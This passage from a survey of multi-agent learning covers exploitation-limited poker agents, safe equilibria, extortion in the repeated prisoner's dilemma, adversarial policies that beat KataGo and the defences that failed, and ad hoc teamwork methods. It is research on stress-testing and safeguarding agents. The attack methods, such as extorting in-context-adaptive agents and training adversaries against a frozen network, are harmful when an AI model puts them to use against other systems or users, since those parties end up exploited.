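| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing switch to a best response | 0.034 | not computed |

Li and Huang emphasise that their method earned 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing switch, which waits for proof that a weakness is profitable. But the fixed restricted response earned nearly as much as their method and happened to stay within the budget, so adjusting p probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. The main advantage of adjusting p is that it enforces the budget. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248. The strategy in the second row of the table, which is the poker equivalent of diluted paper, exceeded the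 budget almost fourteenfold.

One test opponent misled the agent by showing an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switching to the most damaging reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with a budget and 1.25 without one. Against an opponent that played the most damaging reply in every hand, the agent lost 1.79 chips per hand without a budget, while its expected loss with one never exceeded 0.0633. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and a simple form of Liar's Dice. They found no loss beyond the calculated limit, apart from a small allowance for rounding in the solver.

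Confirming small weaknesses takes a long time. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent must see that kind of situation about 1,000 times to confirm the difference, but it comes up only 40 to 155 times in 800 hands. In a version of the test with different statistical settings, the agent began to exploit one of the 12 slightly flawed opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. Even large mistakes can stay hidden if they occur in rare situations. Three opponents in the larger Leduc game would have lost about 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect response, but the agent won nothing from them in 800 hands.

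### Outside two-player zero-sum games

These guarantees depend on a special property of two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an opponent pursuing its own interest also does the agent as much harm as possible. An equilibrium policy therefore guarantees the agent its security level. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) explain in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that this is true even if the two players have different equilibria in mind.

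In other games, an equilibrium policy may be risky. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, gives a version of Chicken in which two drivers approach a narrow bridge. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, both swerve 90% of the time. A driver who does this against someone who always goes straight averages

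0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9,

whereas always swerving guarantees at least −1.

Ganzfried proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that the other player tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise acts in its own interest. In this game, the agent follows the equilibrium policy when ε is below 0.1 and always swerves when ε is higher. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* similarly balances a prediction of the co-player's behaviour against worst-case performance, using the agent's confidence in the prediction and a chosen safety margin.

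An agent can always guarantee itself its security level by treating its co-player as purely hostile. Milec and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of what the co-player wants. But the security level may be very low, as in the trading game, where it is 0.

Risking only past gains also fails there, because the buyer begins with an empty account and earns nothing without trading. It could instead begin with a stake of 3, enough for one deal. If the seller honours ten small deals, the balance rises to 23. The buyer could then risk a deal seven times the usual size, but not the hundredfold deal that the patient cheat was waiting for. Whatever the seller does, the buyer can't lose more than its original 3. The drawback is that an honest seller has to wait longer for large orders.

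The other player's mistakes may not help the agent. A seller that loses a parcel through incompetence hurts both itself and the buyer, so the buyer gains nothing that it could later risk. With three or more players, two may also act together against the third, which an equilibrium policy doesn't guard against.

### How to extort an agent that adapts

When both sides can gain, an agent may stay above its security level and still get a bad deal. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) therefore defines an agent as non-exploitable if its opponent has no incentive to adopt an algorithm that holds the agent to a fair share or less. Unlike an agent that only adapts, the paper's agent switches to a policy that enforces a fair division when it finds evidence of exploitation.

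Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose the co-player always defects after the agent defects, but cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates. Cooperating costs the agent 1 in the current round. It also raises the chance that the co-player will cooperate in the next round from 0 to 0.6, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The agent's best response is therefore to cooperate every time, except in the last round. It then averages

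0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2,

while the co-player averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies, known as extortion, in 2012. Extortion works only on a player that responds to incentives. A player that always defected would give the extorter nothing, though it would get nothing itself.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this weakness can lead agents to cooperate. Earlier work on the same idea divided agents into naive learners, which updated their policies quickly, and others that learned to influence those updates. Weis and colleagues removed this division and trained ordinary neural networks that could adapt in context, changing their behaviour during a game based on what had happened so far. The networks' weights changed only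 during training, between games.

The game was the prisoner's dilemma above, repeated for 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents weren't told which kind of player they were facing, so they had to work it out from the other player's moves.

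The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods tested. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a model to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and then favours the actions that turned out better.

Two changes to the training made them defect instead:

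- **Identified opponents.** The researchers told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced another learner or a fixed player and, if a fixed player, gave it the five probabilities.
- **No fixed players.** The agents trained only against another learner. For predictive policy improvement, the researchers also replaced the initial training data, which had come from games between fixed players, with random moves.

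The agents did not need to infer an opponent's strategy from its behaviour in either case. The two changes may also be more alike than they seem, because an agent that can recognise other learners can use a separate policy for them, so its games with fixed players need not affect how it treats learners.

Weis and colleagues then studied the route to cooperation in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed players. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and move towards the best response.
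2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in a way that made the frozen agent cooperate on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion pushed the other to cooperate more during a game. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and both became more cooperative.

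The arithmetic of extortion may explain why the third stage works. If each player rewards cooperation more than half the time, each earns more by cooperating more. As both cooperate more, neither keeps its advantage. Training in the mixed group combines these pressures, because the fixed players keep the agents adaptable and the other learners keep trying to exploit that adaptability.

The results varied with the training method. In the second stage, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from full cooperation. The extorter trained with predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9, which was more than its co-player earned but less than it would have earned from full cooperation. In the third stage, A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

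### How much can one game support?

Weis and colleagues conclude that training against varied co-players is a scalable way to produce cooperation, and suggest that it could work for large foundation models, which already adapt in context. Their two ablations are good evidence that in-context inference matters in this game, but it is much less certain that their results extend to larger settings.

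Extortion is unusually easy in the prisoner's dilemma because there are two players and two actions, each player sees every move, and the same pair stays together for 100 rounds. In a larger group, an agent that withholds cooperation from a defector may also punish everyone else. If partners leave after a few rounds, the agent has little time to influence them. If actions are partly hidden, it may not know whether it has been cheated.

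The cooperating agents had trained alongside each other, so they weren't strangers in the usual sense. With predictive policy improvement, each of the 30 training phases added 20,000 games. An agent from another developer might respond to pressure differently. The fixed players were varied, but all of them remembered only one round.

The second stage may be more relevant to a deployed agent than the final result, because many such agents, like the frozen agent, adapt during a conversation while their weights stay fixed. An adversary that can play many times against a copy of such a model is in the position of the extorter. Mutual extortion led to cooperation only when both sides could keep learning.

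### Finding the blind spots of Go programs

An agent that has stopped learning can be exploited by a much weaker opponent. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a perfect policy could not be exploited, and by the early 2020s the best programs were much stronger than human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat one of these programs, KataGo, while KataGo's network stayed fixed. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

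The attacking program's most effective method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. The same method worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Keeping a program's code private therefore only partly protects it once somebody has found a weakness in a similar program.

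In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (first released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that feature the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
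| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defended programs could beat the original attacker, but none could withstand the new attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick but not to recognise the general danger.

The final check in Li and Huang's method would expose this kind of blind spot, because it looks for the most damaging reply to the entire policy. But in 2026 they could run it only on games small enough to search completely. The main version of Leduc hold'em has 288 distinct decision situations, while Go has about 10^170 legal positions. Li and Huang leave even full-scale poker to future work, where the check would have to approximate the worst reply. A Go program's designers can still train attackers to look for weaknesses, but failing to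 find any doesn't prove that none exist.

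## Can training prepare an agent for partners it has never met?

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has produced superhuman programs for zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, an agent trained this way learns to work with its copies but can fail with other partners.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten unmarked levers, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself, known as self-play, settles on one of the nine at random. Two agents that trained separately will match only one time in nine and score an average of 0.11. They could have scored 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, the only one that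 stands out. Self-play doesn't teach them to choose it, because an agent can score 1 with its copy.

Researchers call an arbitrary solution of this kind a convention. Conventions matter a great deal in Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same method, varying only the random seed and details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

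Other-play trains an agent with a copy of itself while randomly relabelling whatever the rules treat as interchangeable. In one game, two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Because the agent and its copy see the levers in different orders during training, they can't rely on a particular 1-point lever, and they learn to choose the tenth. In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the average score between independently trained agents to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

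Other-play works best if the partner's designer has also prepared for strangers. An other-play agent scores nothing when it meets a self-play agent fixed on the fourth lever. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the setting as one in which the agents agree on a learning rule and then train separately. Nobody can ensure such an agreement in an open environment, so much of the research instead tries to expose the agent to many conventions.

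### Manufacturing strangers

Researchers usually generate a varied set of partners, train the ego agent with them, and test it with partners it hasn't seen. The co-players an agent meets in training or testing are called its background population. As in type inference, the agent has to work out during play which kind of partner it has, but here an algorithm has produced the partners it trained with.

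Fictitious co-play (FCP), the method of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), uses 32 agents, each trained by self-play from a different random start. It keeps three versions of each agent: one untrained, one about half as good as the final version, and one fully trained. The ego agent therefore trains with 96 partners that vary in their conventions and skill. But these partners cover only the conventions that self-play tends to reach.

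Adding training partners doesn't always add useful variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. A measure that compares actions would count these as different strategies, although a cook from either team could join the other and work just as well. The side from which a cook brings the onions matters much more, because a partner expecting them on the right may not know how to respond if they arrive on the left.

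*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) presents BRDiv, a method that looks for partners that require different best responses. It trains each partner together with an agent that responds to it, then tries every responder with every partner. Training favours partners that do well with their own responder and badly with the others. CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method, adds one convention at a time. Each new convention has to do well when paired with a copy of itself and badly when paired with the earlier convention it is most compatible with.

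### Partners that ruin the game

Rewarding partners for failing with other teams can teach them to fail on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A teammate from its own training picks the plate up, but a stranger doesn't, and the cook then ruins the meal. The two teams look incompatible even if they cook in the same way. CoMeDi counters this with mixed-play, in which a game begins with a random mixture of moves from the cook's own team and from strangers. At a random moment, without notice, the game switches to ordinary play with the cook's own team, and the cook earns points for doing well. The cook can therefore no longer use the plate to tell when sabotage will be rewarded.

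Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a different rule in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. An adversary may look for its partner's weaknesses, but its policy must be a best response to some possible partner. In their example, the rule excludes an action that costs both players a point whatever the other does, because that action is never a best response. The adversary can still choose an action that matches B when its partner always plays A. The partner therefore learns to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any adversary that follows the rule.

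To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues train each adversary with a second agent called a manipulator. The adversary tries only to do well with its manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the habits the adversary learns clash with the agent under test.

*ROTATE* generates partners while the ego agent is still learning. It alternates between training a new partner to expose the ego agent's current weaknesses and training the ego agent with all the partners so far. A weakness here means high regret. To discourage sabotage, the partner's objective also includes λ times what it earns with its best response. In the simplest version, which measures regret only from the start of the game, a partner that maximises this objective must be able to earn at least

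λ/(λ + 1) × (the most any team can earn) + 1/(λ + 1) × (the least the ego agent could earn with any partner).

With λ = 3, that is three-quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

A partner can pass this test and still be useless later in the game. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It does well with a partner that keeps its distance, but once it stops, nobody can finish a dish. The full method therefore measures regret and competence from all the situations that arise in training. The robot's behaviour would look the same whether it stopped because its designers put safety first or because stopping raised the ego agent's regret, so *ROTATE* defines sabotage by the training objective rather than the behaviour.

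One test used a five-round game with an action that cost both players a point and ended the game. Partners trained on simple regret were almost certain to take that action in more than a third of the possible situations, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never took it. ROTATE also did best with unseen partners on five of six larger tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook had everything needed to work alone. In another kitchen, moderately cooperative training partners prepared the ego agent better than the most cooperative ones.

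Even perfect training can't always remove regret. Suppose two agents must each grab a different object at the same moment. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no policy is best with both partners.

### A controlled comparison

Researchers had tested these methods with different partners and different amounts of tuning, which made the results hard to compare. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library released in September, made a large controlled comparison practical. Training one method with 300 random seeds took 126 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours for older code.

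The comparison used two sizes of level-based foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. For most methods and tasks, the researchers tried 140 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. FCP had only 90 combinations, so they tried them all. They used a guided search in the harder kitchen. They selected settings using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test.

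Each method for generating partners had 195 million steps in total to train both the partners and the ego agent, or 390 million in the harder kitchen. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds and scored it relative to the best known response to each test partner.

No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. FCP's success was surprising because its limitations had motivated many of the more elaborate methods. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled for computation less carefully.

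Some test partners were hand-written programs or imitations of human players, but others came from BRDiv, CoMeDi and standard joint training. An agent could therefore have trained with partners very similar to a test partner it had never met. In *ROTATE*'s experiments, FCP did especially well with test partners that resembled its training partners.

### When do partner models help?

*JaxAHT* also tested whether the ego agent benefits from an explicit model of its partner. It compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with LIAM and MeLIBA, which add a learned summary of the partner's behaviour. All three agents had a memory of earlier events.

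| Task | Effect of an explicit partner model |
|---|---|
| Level-based foraging, both sizes | Little or no benefit |
| Overcooked, easier kitchen | LIAM and MeLIBA both beat PPO |
| Overcooked, harder kitchen | MeLIBA beat PPO |
| Small Hanabi | LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO |

The text reports that MeLIBA has an advantage in Overcooked with both FCP and CoMeDi training partners, but a figure caption links the benefit to CoMeDi's more varied partners.

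The proposed explanation is that Overcooked partners take different roles. If one cook fetches onions, the other should deliver soup, so the best response depends heavily on the partner. In the other games, an agent with a memory may learn enough about its partner without being explicitly trained to. Training it to predict the partner as well could then interfere with learning to earn rewards.

This is plausible, but the cited evidence that agents can learn about partners without an explicit model comes from Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments in Overcooked, the same game in which explicit models helped. The games also differ in other ways, such as how much information they hide.

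A better test would use a single kitchen and compare partners that stick to one job with partners that do whatever is needed. If roles explain the result, MeLIBA's advantage should shrink with the flexible partners. To test for interference, researchers could vary the weight given to the prediction task in small Hanabi and see whether reducing it brings scores back towards PPO's.

Modelling a partner may also help more when partners' goals can differ. In the foraging game of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, where partners could want different fruit, modelling the partner helped most when there was no other cue to its goals. In JaxAHT's foraging games, where all the agents shared the same reward, it made almost no improvement. The methods also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

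### Learning from recordings

In-context reinforcement learning trains a sequence model on recordings of other agents' play, in the hope that the model will adapt in context to partners it hasn't seen. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only a five-by-five patch of the kitchen.

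The training data came from recordings of agents learning to work with 80 partners from FCP, CoMeDi, BRDiv and a variant of BRDiv. Algorithm distillation (AD) learned to continue these recordings, which ran from early failures to later success. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learned to predict what a fully trained agent would do. AMAGO learned from the same data which actions earned more reward. The test partners were hand-written programs that usually acted differently from the training partners in the same situation.

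| Method | Average score, familiar kitchens | Average score, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| AD | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| DPT | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

These averages partly reflect the partners' abilities. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most self-sufficient partners scored between 35 and 40 even with a teammate that acted at random. It is more revealing that AD and DPT barely improved over 100 episodes with the same partner. In one kitchen, AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4 with the least capable partners, while random actions scored 0.

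Larger models, a recurrent network and direct information about the partner's actions didn't produce reliable adaptation. Extending the history to 10,000 steps helped in some kitchens but made little difference in the hardest. The models did somewhat better with new partners from the training algorithms but still barely improved during play, so unfamiliar kinds of partner didn't fully explain the failure.

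Other networks have adapted in context, including those that learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the cooks that reassigned work when their partner changed. Those agents learned by playing, whereas Jing and colleagues' models learned from recordings. This difference may matter, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The models were also small and trained from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

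### Leading as well as following

An agent that trains only with inflexible partners learns to follow, so it may accept a poor convention from a partner that could have used a better one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare this to two people who share several languages and have to find the best one for a task.

Suppose a partner begins in a language worth 0.6 per round, and a better one is worth 1. With 11 rounds left, following the partner earns 6.6. Trying the better language for one round earns nothing in that round. If the partner then switches, the remaining ten rounds earn 10; otherwise the agent can return to the partner's language and earn 6. The attempt is worthwhile if the partner is more than 15% likely to switch.

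ConventionPlay trains an agent to make such attempts in three steps:

1. It trains a set of partners that each stick to one convention.
2. It trains several followers, each with a limited selection of those partners. Some followers never learn the most valuable conventions.
3. It trains the ego agent with both groups, so the agent has to find out what each partner can do.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game and a game where two agents meet at a landmark. The table shows how much of the best achievable payoff each method earned with new adaptive partners when some conventions were worth more than others. SyKLRBR is a method based on levels of reasoning.

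| Method | Matching game | Landmark game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to fixed partners | 65.4% | 78.5% |
| FCP | 64.4% | 74.2% |
| SyKLRBR | 59.1% | 81.1% |
| ConventionPlay | 75.2% | 88.8% |

When all conventions were worth the same, ConventionPlay had little or no advantage. Two copies of it also did badly together in the matching game with unequal values, earning 60.4% against 91.7% for two SyKLRBR agents, perhaps because both copies tried to lead. The games were simple and the researchers used only three random seeds, so the results show that probing can be learned but not how well it would work in more complex environments.

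### When the partner wants something else

Most of these methods assume, as ad hoc teamwork does, that the agents have a common goal, and *ROTATE* also assumes that the partners an agent will meet act in good faith. Generated partners differ in their conventions and skill, but all earn the same reward as the agent being trained.

The safeguards against sabotage can remove the training partners that an agent among strangers most needs to meet. In the trading game, the best response to the hostile seller is never to trade. A method that selects partners for high regret would choose this seller to train a buyer that trades too readily. But no buyer can earn more than 0 with this seller, so a rule that some buyer must be able to earn at least half a point would exclude it.

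Lauffer and colleagues' rule adapts better to conflicting goals because its criterion is the seller's own payoff. A seller that profits from cheating is playing a best response when it cheats, so it stays in the training population. The rule would still exclude a seller that gave up its own profit just to hurt the buyer.

Probing also becomes less reliable when the partner may have a different goal. A partner with the same goal that refuses a better convention probably can't follow it, but one with a different goal may be able to follow it and refuse in order to get its own way. Sriraman and colleagues suggest extending ConventionPlay to such cases but haven't tested it there.

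A designer can add hostile and selfish partners to the training population but has to decide how common they should be. Too few may leave the agent easy to exploit, while too many can teach it never to cooperate, as happened to Villin and colleagues' maximin agent.

### Checking a policy before using it

A designer can also test a trained policy against an explicit requirement before deploying it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this using recordings of earlier play. The designer supplies several candidate policies, a list of possible teammate types and one or more requirements, such as a limit on average collisions.

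1. It uses part of the data to estimate how the environment works and which types the teammates are.
2. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would have done, giving more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often. If the recorded agent traded half the time and the candidate would trade 90% of the time, for example, a recorded trade has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.
3. It calculates a cautious lower limit for each candidate's average result.
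4. It discards every candidate whose limit falls short of a requirement and returns the one with the highest estimated payoff among the rest. If none remain, it returns "No Solution".

Suppose the requirement is an average loss of no more than 0.1 per deal, with an allowed error rate δ of 0.05. If the designer repeated the procedure many times with fresh recordings, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy that broke the requirement. The guarantee covers the average, so an individual deal can still go badly. The method may also fail to find a policy, or return one that isn't the best available.

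This guarantee requires a version of the calculation based on Bernstein's inequality, which is valid for limited data. A version based on Student's t-test needs fewer recordings but assumes that the estimates are roughly normally distributed, and in a modified game of blackjack it occasionally returned an unacceptable policy when there was little data. The Bernstein version returned no unacceptable policies in the three test games, but in blackjack and level-based foraging the method needed about 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned a policy. In a simpler coordination game, choosing the policy with the best estimated payoff without the safety check gave an unacceptable policy 10% to 25% of the time.

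The calculation doesn't depend on what the teammates want. A wrong guess about their types makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, provided the designer knows the policy that produced the recordings. However, the teammates must behave as they did in the recordings, and their behaviour must not depend on which policy the ego agent adopts. A seller that learns to take advantage of the buyer's new policy would break the second condition. The patient cheat is a problem even if it never changes its rule, because recordings of small deals contain no large ones to reweight. The guarantee also no longer applies if other teammates replace the recorded ones.

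## How can an agent plan when others join and leave?

In most of the training methods covered so far, the same agents stay together for a whole game. If agents can join or leave mid-game, the number of joint actions changes each time. With five actions each, three teammates have 125 joint actions and four have 625, and a network built for three has no input for the fourth. What the ego agent has learned about a teammate is useless after that teammate leaves, unless it returns. A good plan may also depend on agents that haven't joined yet.

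### Waiting for a neighbour to refill

Suppose two firefighting crews without radio contact are fighting a large fire that neither can put out alone. One crew runs out of suppressant and leaves to refill. The other has enough for one more turn. It could put out a small fire nearby, worth 5, or save its suppressant until the first crew returns and help put out the large fire, worth 10. The large fire does 1 unit of damage for every turn the crew waits, so waiting is better if it expects the first crew back in fewer than five turns.

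To make this choice, the crew has to work out whether its neighbour has left and how long refilling takes. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of doing so. In the first, post hoc reasoning, the crew infers an absence from its effects. Suppose the fire shrinks with probability 0.8 in a turn when both crews spray it and 0.1 when only one does. If a crew is 90% sure that its neighbour is there, it should lower that estimate to 67% after one turn in which the fire doesn't shrink, and to 31% after a second. By then it has probably wasted two turns' worth of suppressant.

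The second way is to predict absences. The crew counts how often a neighbour's suppressant goes from full to half full, from half full to empty, and from empty back to full, and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each change. It can then plan for the neighbour leaving and returning.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested both methods in six simulated forests with two to five crews, running each 30 times for 100 steps. The table shows the average total reward for three of the forests.

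| Forest | Predicting absences | Post hoc reasoning | Fighting a random nearby fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crews, simplest layout | 16.6 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Three identical crews | 49.6 | 44.3 | 26.4 |
| Five crews | 103.7 | 87.5 | 56.0 |

In the five-crew forest, crews that predicted absences chose to save suppressant 28 times as often as crews that reasoned about absences only after they happened, and the fires were less intense on average. However, the predicting crews had first learned the refilling pattern by practising in simulation, while the others assumed that every change in suppressant was equally likely. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this practice, which a crew meeting its neighbours for the first time at a real fire would not have had.

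Neither method can distinguish a neighbour that has left from one that is present but chooses not to act. This matters little in the current turn, because the crew gets no help either way. It matters more for planning, because a neighbour that is refilling will come back to help, while one that is avoiding work may not.

### Polling the neighbours

Planning of this kind had worked with up to five agents. When Eck and colleagues tried the 2016 method with ten, it had not produced a usable policy after almost a week. Much of the difficulty is keeping track of who is present. If each of 40 neighbours may be present or absent, there are 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations.

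Eck and colleagues avoided this by storing each neighbour's presence in the crew's model of that neighbour, not in the shared state. The problem then grows in proportion to the number of neighbours instead of doubling with each one. They also ignored agents' identities, because the effect on a fire depends only on how many ground crews and how many helicopters fight it. Their tests had up to 1.27 × 10^30 joint actions, but never more than 9.7 million sets of counts.

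If only the counts matter, a crew can estimate them as a pollster would. It models a random sample of its neighbours, predicts what each will do and assumes that the rest divide up in the same proportions. To estimate the share of N similar neighbours taking an action to within an error e, the crew needs to model at least

n = Nc / (N − 1 + c), where c = (t / 2e)².

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 for 95% confidence. With 50 neighbours, the crew has to model 34 for an error of 0.1 but only 18 for an error of 0.2. The saving is greater in large populations. For an error of 0.1, about 90 neighbours are enough in a population of 1,000, and about 100 are enough however large the population is. (OASYS describes the sample as growing logarithmically with the population, but under this formula it levels off.)

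A sample works here because no single neighbour matters much, but that may not be true if a few are hostile. If three of the 50 were saboteurs, a random sample of 18 would miss all three about a quarter of the time. Even if the sample included one, it would be a poor guide to which of the other neighbours to avoid.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

The 2016 planner worked out in advance what to do in every situation. Eck and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which plans only from the current situation by simulating possible futures:

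1. The crew draws a possible state of the fires from its current belief, along with a guess about which of the neighbours it models are present.
2. It chooses an action for itself, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations but sometimes trying others.
3. It predicts the actions of the neighbours in its sample and uses their proportions to draw actions for everyone else.
4. It simulates the effect on the fires, along with any departures and returns, and repeats from step 2 until it reaches its planning limit.
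5. It adds the resulting payoff to its running average for each action it tried, then starts another simulation.

When time runs out, the crew takes the action with the highest average.

The tests had up to 50 agents, and each fire needed at least 10, 20 or 30 of them working together, depending on its size. Agents that ran out of suppressant were away for two steps on average. The strongest alternative to tree search was an easier form of planning that assumed the crew could see the whole state. With 5 to 20 seconds of planning, tree search earned significantly more than this alternative in four of five set-ups and about the same in the fifth.

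In four of the set-ups, crews did better when they modelled fewer neighbours. Their predictions were less accurate, but the time they saved let them simulate more futures. Modelling fewer neighbours reduced performance only in the simplest set-up, where crews had time to simulate plenty of futures even when they modelled every neighbour.

OASYS also describes an extension from 2022 in which agents can tell each other whether they are present. An agent sends a message when it expects the effect on others to outweigh the drawbacks of sending it. These messages improved coordination, but an agent with conflicting interests might gain by lying about its presence.

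All this planning work covers agents that leave and return, but not new arrivals. It assumes that each agent knows its neighbours' capabilities and motives, but not which of them are present.

### A value that grows and shrinks with the team

Graph-based policy learning, which Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows new agents to arrive at any step. It learns from experience, without a model of the environment or of the other agents' goals.

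A recurrent network summarises each agent's behaviour so far in a vector of numbers, which serves as the agent's inferred type. When an agent leaves, the learner deletes that agent's vector, and when one arrives, the learner starts a new vector. Nobody has to label the types, because the network learns to produce vectors that help the other two parts.

A graph neural network treats the agents as connected points that exchange information. It takes the vectors and returns a probability for every action each teammate might take. It uses the same weights for every agent, so the number of agents can change without retraining.

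**A joint value.** Two further networks estimate how the agents' actions affect the learner's long-run payoff, one for single agents and one for pairs. The value of a joint action a is

Q(a) = Σ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ),

where the first sum runs over the agents present, including the learner, and the second over pairs of them. An arrival adds terms to the sums, and a departure removes them.

The learner doesn't know what its teammates are about to do, so it weights each term of the joint value by the predicted probability of the teammates' actions in that term. Suppose the learner and two teammates, Ana and Ben, can each go to an eastern or a western fire. The learner predicts that Ana will go east with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.3. The learner adds 1 to the joint value if it goes east and 2 if it goes west. Each teammate adds 1 wherever it goes. Each pair of agents adds another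 4 if both go east, 2 if both go west and nothing if they split up.

| Term | Learner goes east | Learner goes west |
|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 1 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben individually | 2 | 2 |
| Learner with Ana | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Learner with Ben | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Ana with Ben | 0.24 × 4 + 0.14 × 2 = 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Total | 8.64 | 7.04 |

The learner should go east. If Ana leaves, the terms involving her disappear and the totals become 3.2 for east and 4.4 for west, so the learner should now go west. It can switch immediately, without retraining.

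Splitting the value into individual and pairwise terms also saves computation. Five teammates with six actions each can act in 7,776 ways, but there are only 360 combinations of actions for pairs of teammates. But the value can't be split this way in some tasks. If a fire shrinks only when three crews spray it together, no sum of individual and pairwise terms can represent that exactly. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this split can reduce payoffs in some environments.

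Graph-based policy learning accounts for future arrivals only through the long-run payoffs from training, without explicitly predicting who will arrive next. Its value estimates may therefore be wrong if agents later come and go at a different rate.

### What the experiments showed

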